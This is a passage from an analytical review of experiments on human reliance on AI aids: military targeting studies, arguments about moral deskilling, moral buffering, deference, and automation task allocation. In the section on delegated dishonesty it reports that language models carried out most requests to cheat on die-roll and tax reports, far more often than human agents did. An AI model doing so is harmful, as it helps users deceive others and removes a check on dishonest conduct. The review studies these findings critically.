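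If so, the experiment mainly measured recognition. A cadet who takes a camera for a rifle and shoots to protect her colleagues has made a terrible mistake, but she may have reasoned about the ethics perfectly well. In this respect the task resembles the aircraft identification at West Point. The scoring also left out a moral question that the briefing had raised. The briefing explained that civilians in the area carried weapons, that this did not make them enemies, and that the gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers then counted every shot at a person who produced a weapon as correct and every decision not to shoot as wrong. A cadet who saw the gun clearly but was not convinced that its owner meant to use it would have lost a mark for her restraint. (Participants did complain that the enemies behaved in an obviously hostile way, so there were probably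 few such cases.)

Deciding how sure to be before firing is still partly a moral judgment. Two gunners may both think an object is 60% likely to be a rifle, yet one shoots and the other waits because they weigh a civilian's life against their colleagues' safety differently. A label might affect that weighing as well as what they think they see. The experiment recorded only the final click, so it can't separate these two effects.

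*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants first classified an ambiguous image as showing enemies or civilians and rated their confidence. An AI then gave them feedback, which they did not know was random. They kept or reversed their classification, rated their confidence again, and then decided whether to fire a missile. Recording all of these steps helps an experimenter tell whether advice changes what people believe is in the picture or how certain they need to be before they kill someone. The Australian cadets could have done the same task with their camera and rifle.

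### Intelligence from an officer or a machine

Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from a human officer. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found this in experiments that used a replica of an AI system that a military uses to choose targets. They reported the results in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). The experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. That is far more than the Belgian and Australian experiments had.

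The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information, as Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He argues that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed, without testing it, that officers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets. His team found no evidence of automation bias and describes the result as algorithm aversion.

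The experiments tested only part of the assumption, though he is right that it needed testing. They compared an AI source with a human one. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's aim as learning whether people defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts. Suppose that officers receive recommendations to bomb a hundred buildings, all of which they ought to reject. They approve 90 if the recommendations come from a colleague and 80 if they come from an AI. They trust the AI less but still approve most of its bad recommendations. To find out whether people check an AI's advice well enough, an experimenter would need a wrong-advice trial, with bad targets that people could recognise by checking.

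The same comparison would have missed most of the problem among the Greek teachers, who left much of the error in a harsh mark uncorrected, regardless of who they thought had given the mark.

"Aversion" may also be the wrong word for what the Israeli personnel did. If the officer and the AI were equally reliable, the participants either trusted the AI too little or the officer too much, and the difference in trust doesn't show which. When many civilians may die, it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence from any source. On that view, the participants treated the AI about right and should have been equally wary of the officer.

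The effect of explanations is hard to judge for the same reason. More detail could close the gap by making people approve more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the officer's. The researchers report that explanations led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, but a detailed explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. If the explanations work as they should, people will approve more of the lawful strikes and fewer of the unlawful ones. An increase in approvals of both would be a step towards approving strikes without scrutiny, which the scholars were worried about.

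The Israeli results are compatible with the Belgian finding that an AI influenced what cadets decided. The Belgian team compared decisions made with an AI to decisions made without one, and an AI's recommendation can sway an officer even if a colleague's would sway her more.

Soldiers' doubts about an AI's targets are also not enough to keep the number of strikes down. Shereshevsky makes a theoretical argument, developed with Yuval Shany, about the speed of these systems. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not require it, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. In his example, a human process identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI generates 50 in a day. Even if officers distrusted the AI so much that they approved only half of its targets, compared with 90% of the human ones, they would approve more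 than 9,000 AI-generated strikes a year, compared with 90 from the human process.

An officer who reviews 50 targets a day may not stay as doubtful as a participant in an experiment. If an AI's first few hundred targets are sound, an officer with other work to do has good reason to check the next one less closely, much as people did when the routine was steady in the 1993 cockpit simulation. An experiment could test this by showing people a long run of good recommendations before the bad ones, which would also resemble work in a targeting cell more closely than a survey does.

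### Which parts of moral judgement the soldiers used

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe ethical decision-making as the skill of recognising what matters morally in a situation, weighing it, reaching a judgement and acting on it. Each experiment required only some of these steps. The Belgian scenarios described the enemies, civilians and allied troops, so participants mainly had to weigh the risks. The Australian gunners had to recognise what someone was holding, but the scoring left them almost nothing to weigh after that. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether a target justified the expected harm to civilians, which is probably the closest of the three tasks to a commander's judgement.

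An aid that flags targets but not civilians might do the most harm to soldiers' ability to notice civilians. A soldier who has spent a year looking at outlined vehicles could overlook the family beside one, and so never weigh their lives. None of the three teams tested for this kind of omission error, although it would be easy to film a clip in which the AI correctly labels a gunman but does not mark a child standing behind him.

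Philosophers who worry about moral deskilling have in mind what happens to such abilities over years. None of these experiments is a removal test of moral skill. The Belgian participants made some decisions without AI, but the researchers used those only as a comparison for the decisions made with it, and the drop in felt responsibility may disappear as soon as the AI is off. A removal test would compare officers' unaided judgement of dilemmas before and after months of using a targeting system, and include a comparison group.

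## Whether reliance on machines weakens moral judgement

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that automated weapons could leave soldiers without the skill to judge when force is justified. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green credits Vallor with the idea and applies it to anyone who hands moral decisions to AI.

1. Judging well in morally difficult situations takes skill.
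2. People acquire and keep this skill by making such judgements repeatedly.
3. Machines that make or shape the decisions leave people fewer occasions to practise.
4. So people who rely on these machines will judge less well, unless they get the practice elsewhere.

Vallor illustrates the first two premises with honesty. An honest person wants to tell the truth and has learned whom to tell, when and how much, first by imitating honest people and then by practising it herself. Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that this skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, because someone can know what is right and still not do it. Bad conduct therefore does not prove that someone has lost a moral skill.

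Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that robots might one day use force more justly than soldiers do. She would still regret the loss of the human skill, much as people regret the decline of handicraft when factories make comparable goods. She also has a practical worry about officers who must approve a system's decisions, such as a counterattack on a computer network. Vallor argues that an officer is fit to overrule the system only if she has made many such decisions herself and learned from her mistakes, which she can't have done if the system has always made them.

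Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of a skill, which would apply to an officer who had made decisions for twenty years before a system took them over. Vallor's argument is more convincing for that officer's successor, who never made those decisions and so never developed the skill.

### Whether moral judgement fades like a technical skill

Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. That question is hard to answer for moral skill, because there is no agreed set of correct moral decisions to score people against. Researchers can still check parts of a judgement, such as whether an officer noticed a school beside a target, or whether she treats two identical cases alike.

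The second premise gets some support from pilots who had stopped flying, but they mainly lost their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight. So moral deskilling may be ordinary skill decay in a job where mistakes kill people. A soldier who has spent five years approving an AI's targets is unlikely to forget that killing children is wrong, but she might more easily forget that farmers in the area start work before dawn. Her decisions would then get worse even if her values stayed the same.

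On Vallor's account, practice must also let people learn from their successes and mistakes and from correction by experts. Many moral decisions offer little such feedback. An officer who orders a strike may never find out who was in the building, and one who calls it off may never find out what the target did next. Years of such decisions could make an officer faster and more confident without improving her judgement. She would then lose less than Vallor supposes if a machine took over those decisions.

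### Whether people practise it elsewhere

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue, unrelated to courage or honesty in civilian life. He quotes a later paper in which she writes that soldiers can acquire it only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. If military courage is just courage in a war, soldiers can develop it at home, and what they have to learn in the field is what is going on around them.

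Hovd argues against Vallor using one of her examples. In 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people around the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a pilot, landed his helicopter between the advancing soldiers and the fleeing villagers to stop the killing. Hovd points out that Thompson came from a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and active in his church. This background may have prepared him for that day at least as well as his experience of war.

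They may have, but many of the soldiers who did the shooting presumably had families and churches too. Evidently neither a decent upbringing nor being in a war was enough. Hovd makes a better argument by observing that modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it. If combat were the only way to learn military virtue, hardly any of them would have it.

However, Vallor needs only the weaker premise that some of what a good officer knows comes solely from making military decisions. A kind and honest accountant would not know how far a bomb's fragments travel or how frightened people behave at a checkpoint. Hovd would call this practical rather than moral skill. The distinction is reasonable, but losing the practical skill could still endanger people at the checkpoint.

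Hovd sees the main danger in institutions. He draws a comparison with basketball, where leagues made tall stars less dominant by widening the lane under the basket, although the players were as good as before. New technology can similarly change what an army can do, and so what a conscientious soldier in it can achieve or prevent. If he is right, testing individual soldiers would not reveal the problem.

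### Whether an aid removes practice or provides it

A decision aid leaves the decision to a person, so it doesn't necessarily reduce their practice in moral judgement. An officer who judges each case before looking at the recommendation gets as much practice as she would without the aid. Vallor expected human supervisors to give each case much less thought than this. Some weapon systems already gave the operator only a fraction of a second to veto an action, and she thought it likely that one person would have to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. Someone working under these conditions carefully considers very few of the many decisions they make.

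Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still play a crucial role in war, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. The pilots' performance is good evidence that soldiers can act well at a distance from the battlefield. But a pilot who steers a drone to its target still has a decision to make, and Vallor is mainly worried about soldiers who have no decision to make.

She also describes "moral upskilling", in which machines could improve moral skill. An aid could give soldiers information relevant to a decision, such as where the civilians are, or show an officer how her past decisions compare with the standards of restraint she is supposed to meet. The information might help only while the aid is on, whereas feedback on past decisions is closer to teaching. In the Turkish school trial, a chatbot that gave hints did not lower later exam scores, while an ordinary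 one did. An aid that prompts an officer to consider who else might be in the building could therefore train her better than one that marks those people on the screen, though the result from schoolwork may not apply to moral judgement.

An aid could also handle the easy cases and give a soldier more time for the hard ones. That helps only if her commander doesn't fill the time with more cases. Vallor prefers to automate only where people consistently make intolerable errors, and to leave soldiers plenty of decisions elsewhere.

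### Moral buffering in a single decision

Moral buffering works much faster than deskilling. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described it in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) as a psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the harm they do. A weapon operator may see symbols instead of people, and a mouse click feels much the same whatever it sets off. If the computer also seems to be a legitimate authority, the operator may feel that the decision was partly the computer's.

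An operator could feel less responsible on her first day with a machine, while her moral skills were intact, and feel fully responsible again as soon as she turned it off. The Belgian cadets who felt slightly less responsible with AI advice did so within a single experiment. Deskilling would take months or years and would persist without the machine. Buffering might eventually cause deskilling if people who feel less responsible think less about their decisions and so get less practice, but that is a further hypothesis.

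### People who let a machine cheat for them

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. The experiments had over 8,000 participants, according to Euro Security's *Deception and fraud* (2025). In the basic task, participants privately saw ten die rolls and reported them one by one. Each report paid the reported number in cents, so always reporting a six earned 60 cents, while honest reporting earned about 35.

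In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some told it what to report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
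|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

The last figure needs some care because the dial had seven settings, and if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Carelessness can't explain most of the result, though, because three quarters of the people who had to write rules looked honest, and people who filled in the six rules at random would almost never have done so. But a participant who chose a middle setting may not have known exactly what the machine would do, and may not have fully decided to cheat.

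Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness tempts people. Someone who asks a machine for profit doesn't have to see herself as a liar, as she would if she wrote "if the roll is 2, report 6". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with the researchers, compares this to asking someone to minimise your tax burden and then looking the other way.

The vagueness of the goal seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked it of machines more often than of people. Independent raters put the share at 40%, so some participants may have been reluctant to admit it. In a similar task, participants could hide income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended a machine to declare 82.9%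 of the income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. No participants used a dial to instruct a human agent, so a vague goal might make instructions to people just as dishonest.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. People who delegate to a machine may lose the check on their conduct that a reluctant colleague would provide. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more.

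None of this is a loss of moral ability. The researchers assigned the methods at random, and using a dial for a minute can't make someone forget that reporting a two as a six is a lie. If anything, the results suggest that the participants' moral sense was working. Someone with no objection to lying would not have needed a vague instruction, because she could have lied just as well when reporting the rolls herself.

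### Giving less when an AI delivers the money

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Around 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer. These participants gave significantly less. A comparison group had an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT.

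Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so perhaps the ones who did already meant to keep more. But people with a generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve the AI, which is evidence against this explanation. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that the AI eased the moral discomfort of acting selfishly for the people who feel it most. It would be safer to compare everyone who could use ChatGPT with everyone who could use the ordinary program, whether or not they used it.

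Other experiments have had mixed results. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech found that people handed over a real moral decision more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. But in Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), people making a similar decision about money felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared it with a machine as when they shared it with another person. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports early results from a large experiment in which delegating to an AI made people less cooperative in three games but more generous in dividing money, which suggests that delegation doesn't always make people more selfish.

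Dealing with an AI can also affect how people behave afterwards. *AI-Induced Indifference* (2024), a conference poster, describes people who received an unfair share of money from either an AI or a person. Those treated unfairly by the AI were less likely to act to benefit others in a later decision than those treated unfairly by a person. The suggested reason is that people blame an AI less, which leaves them less inclined to punish unfairness afterwards. This change in motivation could occur even if people recognise unfairness as well as before.

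### Why deference may be wrong even if nobody loses a skill

Deferring to a machine could be wrong even if it never weakens a person's judgement. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, defend a view of this kind. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which an operator doesn't look at the evidence against the aid's advice, from strong automation bias, in which she considers the evidence and follows the advice anyway. They regard the weak kind as negligence. The strong kind involves deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

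In their example, a system classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that the lump has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking, both of which are warning signs. She concludes that the lump is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because she believes the system is more likely to be right. In their view, this interferes with her agency because she acts against her own conclusion.

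They concede that this doesn't cover an operator who is unsure and decides the system is more likely to be right. They answer that if she keeps replacing correct judgements with the system's errors and never trusts it any less, there is reason to doubt that she is still revising her beliefs in response to evidence. They add that an employer can weaken her sense of her own authority, for example by making her justify every departure from the system's advice.

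Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deferring to a machine fails the people affected by the decision. Armies and hospitals keep a person in charge of life-and-death decisions so that somebody considers what is at stake for those who may be harmed. If that person's only justification is that the system has usually been right, she has given no reason that concerns those people in particular. Jovchevski and colleagues even find a fatal error made through such deference more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

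This objection would hold even if operators judged as well as ever in every test that took the aid away, because they would still have failed to judge while they had it.

The best reply is that deferring can be the more responsible choice. Suppose again that an aid is right in 90% of cases and an operator in 80%. Over 1,000 cases, an operator who always acts on her own conclusion will make 100 more mistakes than one who always defers. If the cases are lumps in the lung, some patients will die because of those mistakes. Most patients would rather have the right diagnosis than one their doctor reached independently. The aid's record is also evidence about whether the patient has cancer.

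Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at tasks they can't check, but they deny that an operator's low self-confidence is enough to justify it. They describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers. This gives him a specific reason to distrust its recommendation on an applicant with an irregular income, but he follows it because the system has usually been right. The American Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 also had a specific reason for distrust, because they had noticed that some of their displays were wrong. They followed the system's classification and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

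This answer is less convincing for the pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment, whom Jovchevski and colleagues present as a close match for strong automation bias. They count only the 38 switches to a wrong answer as bias, not the 29 switches to a right one. But a pathologist who couldn't tell good advice from bad may have reasoned the same way each time. If so, it is hard to see why only the switches to a wrong answer would be failures of duty rather than exercises of judgement.

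The reply is much weaker for moral questions that accuracy can't settle. Engineers can measure how often a system correctly tells a rifle from a camera, but not how often it is right that killing a commander is worth the lives of four neighbours, because people disagree about the answer. An officer who defers to the system on that question can't justify doing so by its record. She could reasonably let it identify the rifle, after studying how often it errs, and still owe the neighbours her own decision about whether the killing is worth their lives.

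### An experiment that could detect moral deskilling

To test for moral deskilling, researchers would have to follow people who make the same kind of moral decision, and do so for long enough that those people could gain or lose skill. They could recruit trainee and experienced officers, test everyone unaided, then randomly assign them to four groups for six months. Three groups would judge twenty simulated strikes a week: one alone, one with an aid that recommends a decision, and one with an aid that only prompts them with questions, such as who else might be in the building. The fourth group would judge no cases, to show whether using an aid is any worse than not practising.

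Everyone would then take three unaided tests. To measure noticing, researchers would give each officer a file of photographs and reports and ask her to list everything relevant to the decision. The file would include easily missed details, such as a timetable showing that the clinic next door opens an hour before the strike.

To test how she weighs considerations, she would judge pairs of cases that differ in one respect, with several days between the two cases in each pair. Raising the expected civilian deaths from two to twelve should make her less willing to attack, but changing the villagers' religion should not. The test works even if people disagree about the right answer to either case.

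To test justifying, researchers would have her explain her decision in writing to someone it harmed. Assessors who didn't know which group she was in would score how well she answered the best argument on the other side. This test is the least reliable of the three, since a fluent writer can defend a bad decision.

A short factual test on weapons and the laws of war would help separate lost knowledge from poorer judgement. The officers should also judge some civilian dilemmas. If those who used the recommending aid did worse on strikes but as well as before on the civilian cases, they would have lost something specific to military decisions, as Vallor's argument predicts. If they did equally well on both, that would support Hovd's view that moral skill carries over from ordinary life.

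Six weeks later, with no aid and no cases in between, everyone would take new versions of the tests.

| Result for the group with the recommending aid | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Worse at first, level with the others at the retest | Moral buffering or low effort |
| Experienced officers fall below their own first scores, those who worked alone do not, and the gap remains | Decay of moral skill |
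| Trainees improve less than those who worked alone, and the gap remains | Failed skill formation |
| Same scores as the group with no cases | Missing practice, with no extra harm from the aid |

The researchers would need about 175 people in each of four groups, or 700 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference (0.3 standard deviations) between two of the groups. They would need twice as many to study trainees and experienced officers separately.

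Vallor doubts that simulations have the moral gravity to produce real virtue, so she might not accept a finding of no harm. Researchers could address her doubt by repeating the experiment with real decisions, such as those of officials who choose which families get emergency housing first. A second official would have to review every decision before it took effect, so that no family missed out on housing because of the experiment.

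## Whether poor task allocation explains the losses

Task allocation is the division of a job between person and machine, including who decides and who checks. Poor allocation, rather than automation itself, may explain the losses. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes most of automation's unexpected problems to designers fixing in advance which parts of a job the machine will do and how much of each.

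To test whether poor task allocation causes the losses, an experimenter would keep the same aid, with the same error rate, and change only which tasks the person and the aid do. If it does, a better division should remove the loss. Switching the aid off would also remove the loss, so the better division should keep most of the aid's benefit as well. In the 1999 flight simulator experiment, students with the aid got 89 of 100 events right, and about 95 seemed within their reach. A well-chosen division of work should bring them close to that number.

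The experimenter also has to say beforehand which division of tasks between person and aid she expects to work. After any accident, someone can claim that a better division would have prevented it, and no experiment could refute such a general claim.

### Four stages that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide what to automate and how far. It divides work into four stages, illustrated here with a hospital example.

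| Stage | What a machine might do |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms |
| Analysing it | Combine the symptoms into a diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | Recommend a treatment |
| Carrying it out | Deliver the drug through an automatic pump |

A machine can do more or less of each stage. When choosing a treatment, it might list several options, go ahead with one unless the doctor objects, or decide alone. The stages are partly independent, so a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to the doctor.

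Researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or extends to later stages. This definition doesn't rank every pair of systems. If one machine diagnoses patients on its own and another only suggests treatments, neither clearly has the higher degree.

The software that drew boxes around polyps and the labels shown to the Australian cadets only supported analysis, while the flight simulator aid and the Belgian AI also recommended an action. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. Designers might therefore reduce the bias by showing the analysis without a recommendation.

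### Keeping the operator involved

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide what to do. These delays were associated with low situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working out an answer to watching a machine do it.

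These people had lost track of the situation, much like Bainbridge's plant operators when they had to take over immediately. One session is too short for anyone to lose the ability to navigate.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a follow-up with 30 students that tested ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer. Boxes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they got there. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. The student, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated options, selected one and carried it out. In some trials the automation failed for a minute at a time and the student had to take over. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the student questions about the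 situation.

Two of the ten divisions are especially useful to compare because in both the student made the plan and chose the boxes. In one, the student and the computer shared the job of eliminating boxes one at a time. In the other, the student queued boxes and the computer eliminated them. Students dealt with considerably more boxes under either arrangement than by hand. But when the automation failed, students who had been queuing boxes took longer to recover and dealt with fewer. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students had been concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the current state of the screen.

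This is good evidence for the claim that poor task allocation explains the losses, since a small change in who did what reduced the harm from a failure. It also shows that leaving the choice to a person doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

The best division of tasks depended on the measure. Students missed the fewest boxes when the computer generated the options, either alone or with them, and they understood the situation better when they did not have to do all the selecting themselves. A designer who wanted to minimise missed boxes would therefore choose a different arrangement from one who worried about failures.

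*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* compared partial and full automation of an attack from an aircraft. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision on releasing the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial than with full automation, which supports leaving the release decision to them for performance as well as moral reasons. But faster responses on that task don't show that pilots would notice if the computer identified the wrong target.

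### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Designers can also change the allocation while people work, which researchers call adaptive allocation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a simulator with the same three tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did two tasks manually while an automatic routine monitored the engine.

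In one adaptive group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed it back to the automation. In the other adaptive group, only people who had been monitoring the routine poorly did so. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the comparison groups. During the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting the routine's failures. After the ten manual minutes, both adaptive groups detected significantly more of them.

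Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim about task allocation. The routine stayed the same, and only the allocation changed, for ten of the ninety minutes. People had to do three jobs by hand during that time. Limiting the change to people who were monitoring poorly reduced this extra work further.

The result doesn't explain why the ten minutes helped. People may have remembered what a faulty gauge looks like, realised that the routine had been missing faults, or become more alert. The experiment ran for only about 40 more minutes, so it is unclear how often an operator on a ten-hour shift would need to take over.

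*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this 1996 experiment, among others, as evidence that adaptive automation improves performance and maintains skills. The experiment's main result concerns how well people monitored an automatic routine, and a person can get better at monitoring without getting better at the task itself. To show that the ten minutes preserved a skill, the researchers would have needed to test people without the automation weeks or months later.

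An alternative is to let operators decide for themselves when to use an aid. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had people gather evidence about the movements of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could choose, they did less of both, but they still did better than in trials without the aid.

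Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly practicing good habits can improve later choices, and they note that operators seldom use optional aids appropriately. Leaving the allocation entirely to the operator is therefore risky. The participants' better results don't prove that they used the aid at the right moments, because a good aid can improve performance even if people turn it on at random.

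### Deciding before seeing the advice

A think-first design makes a person commit to an answer before seeing the aid's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces of this general kind, which make people engage with a problem before they accept an AI's suggestion. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these interfaces than when they saw the AI's answer with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose an interface based on user ratings might reject the one that best prevented overreliance.

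In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, but many members of the public still abandoned correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The cadets, who were better at the task, abandoned correct answers much less often. Answering first therefore seems to protect people best when they already have the skill.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding "epistemic friction", making it slightly harder to accept advice without thinking. Their suggestions include prompting operators to reflect on their decisions and displaying defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a conclusion. For example, the loan officer who knew that a scoring system had too little data on gig workers could see a reminder of this beside the score. Designers would have to use such reminders sparingly, or people might ignore them as the students ignored the word "Verify" in the flight simulator.

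Unlike reminders, a think-first design makes the person practise on every case, but it loses most of the time that the aid could have saved. Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes to read a scan alone and one minute to check an AI's reading. If she has to read 100 scans herself before she sees the AI's answers, the work takes at least 100 minutes longer than if she only checked them.

She could instead read one scan in ten this way, chosen at random, for about ten extra minutes. The hospital would then also have a continuing record of her unaided accuracy. If she used to get 80% of scans right, about 140 such readings would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. At ten a day, that would take about three weeks. (She would know which readings counted, so the record would reveal lost skill better than reduced effort.)

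### A trade-off in eighteen experiments

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). They found that more automation helps while it works but makes performance worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) compare automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

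Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly, then correlated the ranks with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
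|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations show the direction of the effects but not their practical size. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that operators took two seconds longer to recover or that they crashed.

If this pattern holds, it counts against the strong form of the allocation claim. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that designers have to trade good routine performance and low workload against awareness and performance when the automation fails. They found no degree of automation up to which the benefits came without drawbacks, and they doubted the simple rule that medium degrees are best.

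They did find that the losses seemed to rise sharply when systems went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across experiments that compared systems on either side of this line, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They suggest that people who choose their own actions stay aware of the situation, much as people remember words they come up with better than words they read.

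That figure rests on very little evidence. Six experiments crossed the line between analysis and choice, but the published correlations imply that only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Excluding those two experiments weakens the average correlation from −0.34 to about −0.17 across the remaining seven. Designers still have good reason to be careful at the line between analysis and choice, and the finding fits what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about automation bias, but it needs support from other laboratories.

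The ten-level experiment with the boxes, which Endsley and Kaber later published as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), is one of the exceptions in the meta-analysis. Degree of automation had almost no correlation with recovery (0.03) and a positive correlation with awareness (0.60). Recovery depended on whether students had been queuing boxes, which they did at both a low and a fairly high level of automation. Which parts of a task a machine does may therefore matter more than how much it does, as the allocation claim predicts.

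The meta-analysis is also about sudden breakdowns within an experiment. Its conclusion mentions a potential loss of manual skills, but performing badly just after a breakdown is not evidence of skill decay.

### Nuclear operators in a realistic control room

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) examined whether the trade-off also holds for experts doing realistic work. They analysed an experiment in which licensed crews worked through procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer system gave the crews one of three levels of help with the procedures, and they also worked without it.

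Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about relying on results from simple ones. In an earlier exchange, they had agreed with Kaber that researchers should move from artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

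Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their best objection is that the crews had to deal with a valve that didn't close, while the computer system that helped them kept working. A more capable assistant that works should help people deal with a broken valve, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or suggests a wrong step.

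They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure, and Wickens and colleagues suspected that it had too few crews to detect a difference.

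Wickens and colleagues also think the operators' own ratings deserved more weight. When asked directly, the operators reported more problems from being out of the loop when there was more automation. The ratings are relevant, but this objection is weaker, because professionals who have heard for years that automation makes people inattentive might report such problems whether or not they had experienced them.

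The reply shows that the control-room experiment doesn't refute the trade-off, but whether the trade-off holds in control rooms is still an open question, as Wickens and colleagues accept. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts differed from students, but only three of its experiments used experts, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Researchers could settle the question by giving licensed crews a system that occasionally recommends a wrong step, varying how much of the procedure it carries out, and recording what the crews know about the plant just before each error.

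### Why no division keeps all the practice

Better task allocation may not prevent all skill loss because, as Bainbridge argued, automation leaves people the hard cases but removes the practice they need to handle them. An aid saves labour by doing work that would also have given people practice. If an AI reads 40 of a radiologist's 100 scans, she reads only 60. The hospital can choose which 40 the AI reads, and she may learn little from another obviously normal scan, but she still loses whatever practice those 40 would have given her.

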